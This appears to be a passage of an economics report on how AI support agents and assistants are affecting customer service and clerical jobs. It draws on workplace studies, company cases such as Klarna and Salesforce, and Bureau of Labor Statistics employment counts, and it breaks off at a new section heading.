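Suppose a company pays $12 for each contact a person handles, or $12,000 for 1,000 contacts. An AI agent then resolves 700 of them at $0.99 each. The other 300 go to people and cost 20 percent more each, because they are harder or start badly. The total is about $5,000, a saving of 58 percent. If the agent resolves only 400 contacts, the total is about $9,000 and the saving is 25 percent.

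The AI bill in the first case is only $693, so a free model would save the company little more. A higher resolution rate would save much more, because each extra contact the AI resolves avoids a human contact costing over $14. Reliability therefore matters more to customer support than the falling price of AI. The falling price matters more in telemarketing than in customer support, because most telemarketing calls earn nothing.

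The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is nevertheless falling fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that it falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall, five- to tenfold a year.

These estimates hold performance constant, but companies often switch to better models. In Artificial Analysis' tests, xAI's first Grok Voice model cost $3.00 per hour of audio input and passed 52.1 percent of the phone tasks. The third version costs $4.80 and passes 71.6 percent. The best voice models cost about $4 to $6 an hour on this measure. That is well below a US representative's wage, but it excludes the cost of connecting the model to the company's records and paying people to take over failed calls.

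### What happened when support workers got an AI assistant

The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant built on an early language model. The assistant suggested replies during chats, and the workers decided whether to use them.

The company introduced the tool in stages, which let the researchers compare workers who already had it with those still waiting, over the same months. A busy season or a product change would affect both groups, so it should not distort the comparison much.

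Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer support workers with an AI tool resolved about 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled workers improved by about 30 percent. The most experienced and skilled got a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. They also found evidence that the tool helped workers learn and improved their English.

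With a 15 percent gain, 8.7 workers could handle as many requests as ten did before. The effect on novices is unclear, because they become useful sooner, which makes them more attractive to hire, but the company also needs fewer people for the same work.

### What happened when AI handled chats alone

The main field experiment on AI agents took place at Alibaba. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 randomly chosen Taobao workers supervised an AI agent that handled some of their chats, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The agent received only standard issues that Alibaba considered suitable. It worked on 11,069 chats and finished 35 percent of them without a person stepping in. That is far below the rates vendors advertise in 2026, but the model was over two years old by then, so the gap is a poor measure of how much vendors exaggerate.

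Wang and colleagues compared the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish. Customers rated the service on a five-point scale.

| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Change in length | Change in rating | Change in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
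| The worker chose to step in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |

When the agent finished alone, customers rated the service lower but were no more likely to come back with the same problem. A company that tracks only repeat contacts would therefore miss the drop in satisfaction. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's style of communication caused the lower ratings.

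Chats with upset customers went worst. They had usually gone on for a while by the time the software transferred them to workers, who then sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues think the workers believed these chats could no longer be resolved well. Part of the gap may also come from the method, which compares chats in which the customer had already become upset with chats that were similar in other respects. In either case, transferring chats earlier seems sensible.

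Evidence on voice systems is also mixed. According to Wang and colleagues' review of earlier research, voice AI reduced complaints in some cases, but speech recognition failures sent more customers to human staff and left them worse off.

The agent had little effect on the total work at Alibaba. Only 5.8 percent of all chats were suitable for it, and it finished about a third of those it took on, so it settled roughly 2 percent of a worker's chats without help. The average length of all chats fell by 3.2 percent. Workers gave some of the attention this freed to the chats they still handled themselves, which became slightly faster and received ratings 0.09 points higher. Alibaba still paid workers for each chat, including the ones the agent finished.

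## How employers turn automation into fewer staff

An AI system that saves work cuts an employer's wage bill only when the employer pays for fewer hours. Layoffs are the most visible way to do this, but most employers also have slower, less visible ways, which probably account for more of the lost jobs.

### Routes to a smaller payroll

A company might have 1,000 customer service representatives, 700 on its own payroll and 300 at an outsourcing firm. If a new AI system does a fifth of their work, the company needs about 800 people.

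The company could let its contract with the outsourcing firm for 200 representatives lapse. Its own headcount would not change. The job losses would fall on the outsourcing firm's staff, possibly in another country.

It could also stop hiring and let attrition reduce its staff as workers quit or retire. If 30 percent of its own representatives leave each year, it will have 210 fewer of them after twelve months. A hiring freeze requires no severance pay, and the company can end it in a day if the AI system performs poorly.

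The people who leave will rarely all come from the teams where AI saved the most work, so a company that relies on attrition also has to move staff between teams. It might retrain billing representatives to handle complaints, or transfer them to sales. A transfer to sales keeps the representative employed, but it may fill an opening that would otherwise have gone to someone outside the company.

Layoffs are the fastest way to reduce staff. They make sense for an employer that wants the savings this quarter, or whose AI system takes over work faster than people leave. They are also the riskiest way, because the company loses experienced staff and may discover too late that it still needed them.

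### How far attrition alone could go

The 289,500 openings a year that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects for customer service representatives all come from people leaving the occupation. If employers filled none of them, the share of jobs that would disappear in the first year is

289,500 ÷ 2,666,000 = 10.9 percent

The occupation would lose as many jobs in six months as the bureau projects it will lose over the whole decade, even if no employer laid anyone off. If the same share of workers left every year, it would be 29 percent smaller after three years and 44 percent smaller after five.

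The true rate could be a little higher at first. Employers in a shrinking occupation do not replace everyone who leaves, so leavers outnumber openings. Adding the projected loss of about 14,200 jobs a year raises the rate to 11.4 percent. But the rate would probably fall as the freeze went on, because people hold on to their jobs when nobody else is hiring, and without new recruits, more and more of the workforce would be people who have already stayed for years.

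Turnover inside call centres is much higher. Dennis Donovan, a consultant writing in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026), puts it at 30 to 45 percent a year, based on his reading of industry data. Part of the gap arises because a representative who moves from one call centre to another leaves an employer but not the occupation. Call centres may also lose staff faster than the shops and insurers that employ many other representatives.

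A single call centre with 35 percent turnover could shed a third of its staff in a year just by not hiring. If every call centre stopped hiring at once, staff numbers would fall more slowly, because many people who leave go to jobs at other call centres. Without those jobs to move to, they would stay where they were, and turnover would fall towards the 11 percent who leave the occupation altogether.

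The pace of automation strongly affects whether clerks lose their jobs or find fewer openings. If AI takes over an extra 5 percent of the work each year and demand stays flat, employers can make the whole cut by not replacing people who leave. If it takes over 30 percent in one year across the whole occupation, employers will have to lay people off or pay them for idle time.

### What customer service leaders report

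Gartner, a technology advisory firm, surveyed 275 customer service leaders about their staffing. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports the results, which came out in November 2026.

| What leaders reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Moving representatives to other roles within customer service | 71% |
| A hiring freeze | 45% |
| Moving representatives to other parts of the business | 39% |
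| Had cut the number of representatives because of AI | 21% |
| Forced reductions | 20% |
| Plan to rehire within 18 months | 11% |
| Had rehired people after earlier cuts | 7% |

The organisations that cut staff because of AI cut an average of 16.7 percent over 18 months. That is about 11 percent a year, well below normal call centre turnover, so a typical organisation in this group could have made its cuts without laying anyone off.

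Across all the organisations, the reported cuts come to about 3.5 percent over 18 months (21 percent of 16.7 percent). This figure is rough because it gives a bank with 10,000 representatives the same weight as a shop with twenty, and it leaves out organisations that grew.

The 21 percent figure probably understates how many organisations employ fewer people than they would without AI. In an earlier survey of 321 leaders in autumn 2025, Gartner (2025) found that 20 percent had reduced staffing because of AI, while 55 percent had stable staffing and were handling more customers. Some of the 55 percent would presumably have hired without AI. Gartner (2026) reported from the same survey that 63 percent were gradually reducing frontline headcount through attrition. This is hard to reconcile with the 20 percent figure unless many leaders were describing reductions that had barely begun, or did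 not count unfilled vacancies as cuts caused by AI.

According to Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths with AI* (2025), over 80 percent of the organisations surveyed in autumn 2025 expected to reduce the number of representatives. A year later, the share that had done so because of AI had barely changed. The difference between 20 and 21 percent is well within the margin of error for samples of this size.

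Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. If the 7 percent of companies that have already rehired are all among the 21 percent that cut staff because of AI, a third of that group has rehired at least some staff. These figures don't show how many jobs returned, because a company that cut 200 people and rehired 20 counts the same as one that rehired all 200.

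Most of this evidence concerns customer service, and the evidence on clerical work more broadly is mainly forecasts. National Technology News' *50% of firms will rehire staff laid off due to AI* cites a survey by the Chartered Institute of Personnel and Development, a British professional body, in which about one in six UK employers expected AI to shrink their workforce in 2026. Of those, 62 percent, or about one in ten of all employers surveyed, thought that clerical, administrative, junior managerial or professional roles were the most likely to go.

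### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known example of shrinking by attrition. In February 2024 it announced that its chatbot, built with OpenAI, was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time workers, according to Fortune (2024). Outside firms supplied most of Klarna's service agents, so most of any reduction in agents would not appear in Klarna's own headcount.

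Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive's report on the company's filing to sell shares. In the filing, Klarna gave AI as a reason for the decline. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in ITPro's *Klarna has stopped hiring amid its relentless AI efficiency drive* that people stay about five years, so 20 percent leave every year, and "by not hiring, we're simply shrinking". The 21 percent fall in headcount in 2024 is consistent with that explanation. However, Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna also laid off customer service workers.

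Klarna's headcount also fell by 21 percent in 2023, before the chatbot launched in early 2024, so the chatbot cannot have done the work of the people who left that year. Klarna had begun 2023 with steep losses, which would have been a good reason to stop hiring with or without AI. It may also have stopped partly because it expected AI to do more later.

In 2025 Klarna started hiring customer service staff again. Finextra described this as an acknowledgement that people often still want to talk to a human, and OODA Loop reported that the new staff were for "higher-end conversations". Siemiatkowski denied that the AI project had failed. He told a reporter that the chatbot still handled about 1.3 million requests a month, the work of about 800 people. By late 2025 Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. So the company seems to have restored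 some human service while giving more of the routine work to AI.

Klarna reported that its headcount fell by 49 percent and its revenue grew by 104 percent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. Operating expenses fell by only 8 percent, so most of the improvement came from growing without adding costs. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, expects the company to shrink from 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, according to Fortune (2026). With 20 percent of staff leaving each year and no hiring, Klarna would get there in about two years. Taking until 2030 would let it replace roughly half of the people who leave.

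### Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells customer management software, cut its customer support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000. This 44 percent drop is far larger than the average in Gartner's survey. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, announced the figures in August 2025 and credited AI agents that had handled millions of conversations, Customer Experience Dive reported.

Salesforce said afterwards that it no longer needed to fill vacancies for support engineers, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and customer success (the team that helps clients get more out of the software). So the loss of 4,000 positions did not mean that 4,000 people lost their jobs, though the hundreds of transfers account for only some of those positions. Salesforce also sells AI agents to other companies, so a large reduction in its own support staff is good advertising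 for them.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, then reversed the decision within weeks. The bank had introduced an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. According to the union, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

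In August the bank apologised and said the jobs were not redundant after all. It admitted it had not adequately considered all relevant business factors, and let the affected workers keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

Forty-five jobs are very few for a bank of that size. But the case is unusual because the union could challenge the claim that AI had made the jobs unnecessary. Most American employers never have to defend such a claim, so similar mistakes in the United States may go unnoticed outside the company.

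### Uber

The ride-hailing company Uber cut 10 percent of its customer service jobs on July 22, 2026. A spokesperson said the company was working to simplify operations, strengthen in-person collaboration and "continue to embrace AI", according to Bloomberg's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026). Uber had not tied layoffs to AI before. It does not publish how many people work in customer service, so the number of people affected is unknown.

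In the internal memo, AI looks more like a future benefit than the reason the work had disappeared. Megha Yethadka, who runs the organisation, wrote that it had become too complex and that "we cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes". Uber also told remote employees in the organisation to relocate to a hub office. Some will probably quit instead, which would reduce the staff further without adding to the layoff figure.

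Uber's other decisions that year make the role of AI harder to determine. In May it said it would slow hiring because of its internal use of AI. In June it cut 23 percent of its human resources division and insisted that AI was not the reason, according to The Next Web's *Uber cuts nearly a quarter of its HR division*. In September it announced that it would lay off a tenth of its staff. Sriram's *Uber to lay off 10% of staff in biggest cuts since COVID* puts this at about 3,300 people and links the decision to competition from robotaxis. According to Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026), the company did not cite AI. It said it wanted fewer layers of management, including fewer managers with only one or two people reporting to them.

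A company that cut a tenth of all its jobs in September for reasons other than AI might well have cut a tenth of its customer service jobs in July even without AI.

### Do companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway?

Companies have a motive to blame AI for layoffs. Investors tend to prefer hearing that a company has become more efficient to hearing that it hired too many people or that sales are weak. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. The investor Marc Andreessen has called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies that were already overstaffed. Both have money in AI and reasons to play down the harm it does to workers, but they could still be right.

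Economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reviewed the evidence in *What is really happening to jobs* (2026). They accept that some narrow layoffs may result from automation, but find that others seem to come from over-hiring during the pandemic or from a wish to free up cash for AI investments. Alongside its rehiring prediction, Gartner (2026) likewise attributed recent cuts in customer service more to the economy than to automation alone.

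Job cuts that free up cash for AI are hard to classify. If a company dismisses fifty clerks to pay for data centres, AI is in a sense a cause of the job losses, even though no AI system does the clerks' work. The same is true if a company dismisses them because it expects AI to be good enough next year, though that company may have to rehire if it is wrong. Neither case is evidence of what AI can do.

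People often argue that layoff announcements miss most of AI's effect on staffing. According to SIEPR, human resources executives see AI's influence more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. In Gartner's 2026 survey, hiring freezes were more than twice as common as forced reductions, and payroll records also suggest that employers are cutting staff by hiring less rather than by dismissing people. If a company lays off 50 representatives and leaves 150 vacancies unfilled, it has cut 200 jobs, but only 50 would appear in a layoff announcement.

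This reply is right about the size of the gap between layoffs and lost jobs, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the hiring freezes. Employers also stop hiring because of high interest rates, weak sales and pandemic over-hiring, and they can blame AI for a freeze as easily as for a layoff. Klarna's shrinking workforce in 2023 shows how hard it is to tell these reasons apart, even when the company explains itself in public.

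Surveys of employers across all industries find small effects. In US Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5 percent of firms report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80 percent of executives said AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. These surveys cover restaurants and builders as well as call centres, so they could easily miss a large effect in customer service. But they make it unlikely that hidden hiring freezes blamed on AI were already widespread across the economy.

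Employers who announce AI layoffs in clerical and customer service work probably overstate AI's role in those cuts, but their announcements probably also leave out most of the jobs AI has removed. A tally of announcements could therefore be too high or too low. It is better to track how many people work in each occupation and then try to separate the causes of any change.

### What slows replacement

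Connecting an AI agent to a company's records, rules and payment systems is largely a fixed cost, so it favours large employers. Suppose the work costs $600,000, each representative costs $60,000 a year, and the agent saves 30 percent of their time. A company with 500 representatives can save $9 million a year and recover the cost in less than a month, while a company with ten can save $180,000 a year and needs more than three years. Ready-made software lowers the cost for small companies, but they also find it harder to cut staff because someone has to be available to answer the phone.

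Many projects also fall short. Only 11 percent of customer service leaders told Gartner that their most mature investment in generative AI had fully met its main goal, according to Customer Experience Dive. Gartner expects that by 2028 more than half of customer service organisations will double their technology spending without an equivalent reduction in staff, IT-Online reported. Gartner has a commercial interest here, because it sells advice to companies that find these decisions difficult. Still, an employer paying for both software and staff will want to see results before cutting further.

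Some customers want to deal with a person. Gartner surveyed 5,801 US customers in early 2025 and found that 54 percent trusted human representatives more than AI for recommendations about products or services, while 32 percent trusted AI more. The question was about advice, and people may care much less about who changes their address or tracks their parcel. Nearly a third already trusted AI more, which is striking given how much worse the systems were then.

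The law can turn that preference into a right. A 2023 European Union directive on financial services sold at a distance, which member states had to apply from June 2026, lets consumers ask for a person when a company uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain a contract. Spain went further with a customer service law in December 2025, which gave large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and water a year to adapt. These companies may not rely on automated systems alone, and when customers ask for a person, the wait must meet a target of about three minutes for 95 percent of calls. The limit on waiting time matters more for jobs than the right itself, because without it a company could comply by employing a few staff and making customers wait for hours.

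The United States has no general federal right of this kind. In July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require companies to disclose the use of AI and transfer callers to a representative in the United States if they ask. The bill would also penalise companies that move call centre work abroad, so it might protect representatives' jobs in the United States but reduce them in the Philippines or India.

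AI sales calls face a stricter rule. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that a 1991 law restricting robocalls also applies to AI voices. The law lets people sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. Since the Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, federal trial courts no longer have to follow the commission's reading of the law. They could still reach the same conclusion, because the law covers any "artificial or prerecorded voice".

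Even a small risk of being sued can cancel the savings from AI calls. If an AI call costs 30 cents and a person's call costs $3, the company saves $2.70 per call. If each successful claim costs $500, a telemarketer that calls people without their consent loses more than it saves once more than about one call in 185 ends in a successful claim. Consent largely removes this risk, so existing customers are a much safer target for AI sales calls than strangers.

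## What US employment counts show for each occupation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about how many people they have in each occupation. Its latest results, in *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), are for May 2025. The survey leaves out self-employed people, so its counts are slightly lower than the ones the bureau uses in its projections.

### Before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The table compares the average yearly change in employment up to the last count before that date with the change since. For typists, that middle count is from May 2021. The first counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* and its *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*.

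| Occupation | First count | May 2022 | May 2025 | Yearly change before | Yearly change after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 1,854,750 (2002) | 2,879,840 | 2,595,750 | +2.2% | −3.4% |
| Data entry keyers | 376,970 (2002) | 157,380 | 127,080 | −4.3% | −6.9% |
| Telemarketers | 461,890 (2000) | 96,520 | 58,430 | −6.9% | −15.4% |
| Word processors and typists | 257,020 (2000) | 41,930 (2021) | 35,010 | −8.3% | −4.4% |

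The number of typist jobs had fallen 84 percent by May 2021. The main cause was the personal computer, which let managers and professionals type their own letters instead of giving them to typists, according to EdInformatics' *Data Entry and Information Processing Workers*. The decline has slowed since ChatGPT came out, perhaps because the remaining typists do work that is harder to hand to someone else.

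Data entry employment also shrank long before language models. Scanners learned to read printed forms, customers began entering their own details on websites, and employers could send the remaining keying abroad. EdInformatics correctly predicted that keyers would decline more slowly than typists because the technology that replaced them cost more to install. Employment of keyers fell 47 percent between 2002 and 2015, while employment of typists fell 73 percent between 2000 and 2015.

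It is unclear whether data entry employment has declined faster since 2022. The employer survey suggests that it has, but the government's household survey, which asks what jobs people do, suggests a slower decline. In the household survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series for data entry keyers fell by 4.4 percent a year from 2000 to 2022 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. It counted 180,000 full-time keyers in 2025, more than the 127,080 full-time and part-time keyers in the employer survey. Many people who describe their work as data entry must therefore have another job title in their employer's records.

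The number of telemarketing jobs has fallen faster and faster since 2000, by about 3 percent a year until May 2004, 5 percent a year from then until 2015, and 11 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. The national Do Not Call Registry, which lets people opt out of most sales calls, opened in 2003, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* still listed 410,360 telemarketers. Most of the losses came later, so the registry can't have been the only cause. Call blocking on mobile phones, online advertising and offshoring probably contributed.

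If telemarketing had kept shrinking at its 2015–2022 rate, about 67,000 jobs would have remained in May 2025. There were actually about 8,500 fewer. The same calculation for data entry gives a shortfall of about 15,000. AI could explain only these shortfalls, which are a small part of the fall in the two occupations. They are not estimates of AI's effect, since other things also changed after 2022.

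### Customer service

Customer service is the only occupation in the table that went from growth to decline. It added about a million jobs between 2002 and 2022, while companies were building self-service websites and automated phone menus. Before employment began to fall, annual growth had already slowed from 2.6 percent before 2015 to 1.5 percent afterwards.

The number of representatives then fell by 2.7 percent a year between May 2022 and May 2024, and by 4.8 percent, or 130,180 jobs, in the following year. That left almost exactly as many as in May 2015, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *May 2015 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* listed 2,595,990. Total employment grew over that decade, so representatives' share of jobs fell from 18.8 per thousand to 16.7.

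The fall is too large to be sampling error. The standard error for this occupation was only 0.7 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022*. In May 2025 there were 284,000 fewer representatives than in 2022, and about 415,000 fewer than if employment had kept growing at the 2015–2022 rate.

The timing of the decline fits AI, but AI agents that answer calls alone can hardly have replaced many customer service representatives by May 2025. Representatives do most of their work by phone, and voice agents were still failing most of Sierra's realistic phone tests in March 2026. Written chat agents, tools that help representatives work faster, and hiring freezes by employers who expected AI to improve are more plausible causes. Offshoring and retail job cuts could also have contributed. General merchandise retailers employed 213,490 representatives in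 2022, and closing service desks lowers the count even if the retailer uses no AI.

Past technologies give some idea of how fast an occupation can shrink. Digital cameras eliminated two-thirds of photographic processing jobs in ten years, from 86,300 in 2004 to 28,800 in 2014, according to *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025). Employment fell by about 10 percent a year, three times the rate in customer service since 2022. The BLS had anticipated the shift to digital cameras but projected a fall of only 23.6 percent. It correctly did not project losses for truck drivers, whose number grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023 despite years of speculation about self-driving trucks.

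The Bureau of Labor Statistics may be underestimating the decline in customer service jobs too. Its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projects a loss of 153,700 jobs between 2024 and 2034, but the bureau's survey shows a drop equal to 85 percent of that in the first year.

### Secretaries and bookkeeping clerks

The table compares the average yearly change in employment for these occupations between 2015 and 2024 with the change in the latest year. The first period includes the first eighteen months of ChatGPT, so the comparison does not fully separate the time before language models from the time after. The May 2024 counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

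| Occupation | May 2015 | May 2024 | May 2025 | Yearly change, 2015–2024 | Change, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2,944,420 | 2,510,550 | 2,464,940 | −1.8% | −1.8% |
| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive | 2,281,120 | 1,737,820 | 1,706,790 | −3.0% | −1.8% |
| Executive secretaries | 666,490 | 472,770 | 459,910 | −3.7% | −2.7% |
| Medical secretaries | 530,360 | 830,760 | 961,610 | +5.1% | +15.8% |
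| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,580,220 | 1,455,770 | 1,373,680 | −0.9% | −5.6% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 975,890 | 964,530 | 910,180 | −0.1% | −5.6% |

The largest group of secretaries lost 574,000 jobs in ten years, a quarter of its total. That is twice as many as customer service has lost since 2022, but it attracted far less attention. The likely reason, similar to that for typists, is that managers now keep their own calendars, book their own travel and write their own emails. The decline slowed in the latest year, so there is no sign yet that language models have made it worse.

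Bookkeeping clerks are a more worrying case because their numbers had been falling by less than 1 percent a year, then fell by 82,090 in a single year. The number of receptionists had barely declined before falling by 54,350 in one year. One year is too short to establish a new trend in either occupation.

### The occupations that the bureau linked to AI

In 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics named 18 occupations that it thought AI could reasonably be expected to affect. They include customer service representatives, all four kinds of secretaries, paralegals, graphic designers and several kinds of sales representatives. Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* gives the full list.

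Employment in the 18 occupations fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Employment in the 17 occupations other than medical secretaries fell by 1.6 percent, its second annual decline in a row.

Customer service representatives account for most of this fall. The group has about 10 million jobs, so a 0.2 percent decline is a net loss of about 20,000. Medical secretaries gained 130,850 jobs, so the other 17 occupations together lost about 150,000, including 130,180 among customer service representatives. The remaining 16 occupations together shrank by only about 0.3 percent, which is weak evidence of a general decline in AI-exposed work.

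Leaving out medical secretaries is also somewhat arbitrary, because removing any fast-growing occupation makes the rest look worse. The list includes another such occupation, sales representatives for services other than advertising, insurance, finance and travel, which gained 66,680 jobs.

But the list also leaves out bookkeeping clerks, receptionists, general office clerks, data entry keyers and telemarketers. Together, these occupations lost 198,000 jobs in the year, a fall of 3.9 percent. The bureau warned that the list was not "exhaustive or definitive".

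The wider office and administrative support category shrank by 2.6 percent that year, or about 465,000 jobs. Shipping, receiving and inventory clerks, who handle goods as well as records, declined by 4.8 percent, the same rate as customer service representatives. Something other than AI probably caused at least part of the decline in office jobs, and it may have affected customer service as well.

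### Why medical secretaries grew

The Daily Herald links the growth in medical secretary jobs to the boom in health care. More patients mean more appointments to book, more records to update and more insurance forms to send. An office that takes on another doctor has more of this work to do, even if software makes each booking quicker.

The longer record supports this explanation. Since 2015, the number of medical secretaries has grown by 81 percent while the largest group of other secretaries has shrunk by 25 percent, even though both groups have used much the same word processors, calendars and email. A growing industry can add clerical jobs while technology is removing them elsewhere.

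People started seeing doctors more often for reasons other than cheaper medical secretaries, so the growth in medical secretary jobs is not evidence that automation creates its own demand. A bank or a phone company can't count on a similar rise in demand.

The latest jump in the number of medical secretaries, 15.8 percent in one year, is also suspiciously large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 8.8 million doctors, nurses and other health care practitioners and technicians in May 2021 and 9.8 million in May 2025, an increase of 11 percent in four years. If AI had also saved medical secretaries a tenth of their working time, their workload would have had to grow by 29 percent in that one year to explain the jump.

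Some employers may have changed how they report their staff. A person who answers the phone and books appointments at a clinic could be reported as a receptionist or a medical secretary. If every receptionist job lost that year had been re-reported as a medical secretary job, that would explain about 40 percent of the increase in medical secretaries. Hospitals might also have reclassified their telephone schedulers from customer service to the medical category. The totals don't show how often this happened, but if it was common, both the growth in medical secretaries and the fall in customer service are smaller than they look.

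### When fewer workers earn more

Pay does not necessarily fall when an occupation shrinks. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes.

Most jobs combine expert tasks, which require training, with simpler tasks that almost anyone can do. In Autor and Thompson's model, every worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that haven't been automated. If automation removes the simple tasks, fewer people qualify for the job, and those who do earn more. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, which raises employment and lowers pay.

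The main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine work in both jobs. For accounting clerks, much of this work was basic bookkeeping, and the problems that remained required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks no longer had to do some of their harder work, such as calculating prices and compiling inventories, and were left with tasks like counting and stocking goods.

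| 1980 to 2018 | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 538,000 to 1.48 million |
| Average hourly pay, after inflation | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |

*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent, and that inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent while their employment rose by 175 percent. The employment counts come from census data and don't match the employer survey.

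To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. They scored a task as more expert if its description used uncommon words specific to a field. Across 303 occupations, a rise in required expertise was associated with higher pay and lower employment, while a fall was associated with lower pay and higher employment.

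Separately, occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, although their pay did not fall. So the number of accounting clerks may have fallen partly because there was less work to do, as well as because fewer people could do the work that remained.

A simpler explanation is that companies need only so much bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson assume in their model that the price elasticity of demand is greater than one, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raises the quantity bought by more than 1 percent. They acknowledge that if demand is less responsive, higher productivity could reduce employment without any shortage of qualified workers. This seems quite plausible for bookkeeping, since a company doesn't want twice as much of it just because it costs less.

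A language model that settles easy customer service requests leaves the difficult ones to people, just as accounting clerks were left with the harder parts of their job. A model that suggests replies to staff helps novices most, so it could instead open the job to more people and lower its pay, as happened with inventory clerks.

So far, the customer service figures look more like those for accounting clerks. Median hourly pay for customer service representatives rose 4.6 percent in the year to May 2025, from $20.59 to $21.53, while the median for all office and administrative support rose 2.4 percent.

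Median pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If five representatives earn $18, $19, $21, $23 and $25 an hour, the median is $21. If the two lowest-paid leave and the employer doesn't replace them, the median becomes $23. A hiring freeze would also raise the median by keeping out lower-paid beginners. The rise in median pay therefore doesn't prove that the remaining jobs have become more skilled.

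### What the survey can miss

The survey is slow to show sudden changes because it pools responses from three years. The May 2025 estimates use six rounds of data collection, the earliest from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics updates employers' total headcount from other records, but it uses the older responses to help estimate how many of those workers are in each occupation.

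If representatives made up 10 percent of insurers' staff in 2023 and 2024 but only 7 percent in 2025, an equal average of the three years would be 9 percent, and the survey would show only a third of the fall. The bureau gives more weight to the responses that best match the employer it is estimating, so the real lag may be shorter. Still, the latest fall in customer service could partly reflect cuts from 2023, and cuts made in early 2025 may not have fully appeared yet.

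Changes in classification make comparisons over many years harder. In 2015, office and administrative support included 1.93 million stock clerks and order fillers, who are now counted in another category. The published totals for office jobs fell by 4.1 million between 2015 and 2025, and almost half of that drop came from moving this one occupation. The bureau also adopted a new estimation method in May 2021, so the rates of change before 2022 are less exact than they look.

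Job titles change inside companies too. When Salesforce moved support staff into "customer success", those workers may have dropped out of the customer service count even though they still worked there. In the household survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 104,000 full-time telemarketers in 2000, less than a quarter of the number in the employer survey. Part-time work explains some of that gap, but many people who sold by phone probably gave a different job title.

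The survey also doesn't record whether employers use AI. If one insurer replaces 100 representatives with an AI agent and another moves 100 jobs to Manila, the US count falls by 200 but doesn't show the cause of either loss. To separate the two causes, researchers need data on which employers adopted AI and when, or at least a comparison between similar workers with different exposure to it.

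## Studies that try to separate AI from other causes

ChatGPT's effect on jobs is hard to measure because several other changes around the time of its release could also have reduced office hiring. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had started raising interest rates eight months before the release, in the sharpest series of increases in forty years. Technology companies were ending their pandemic hiring boom. More people were working from home, which may have made employers less willing to hire beginners, and students whose education the pandemic had disrupted were starting to look for work.

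Researchers try to separate AI's effect from other causes by comparing groups that AI should affect differently. Some compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI, while others compare employers that use AI with employers that don't. Both methods rely on assumptions about what would have happened without AI, and most of the disagreement is about those assumptions.

### Payroll records of several million workers

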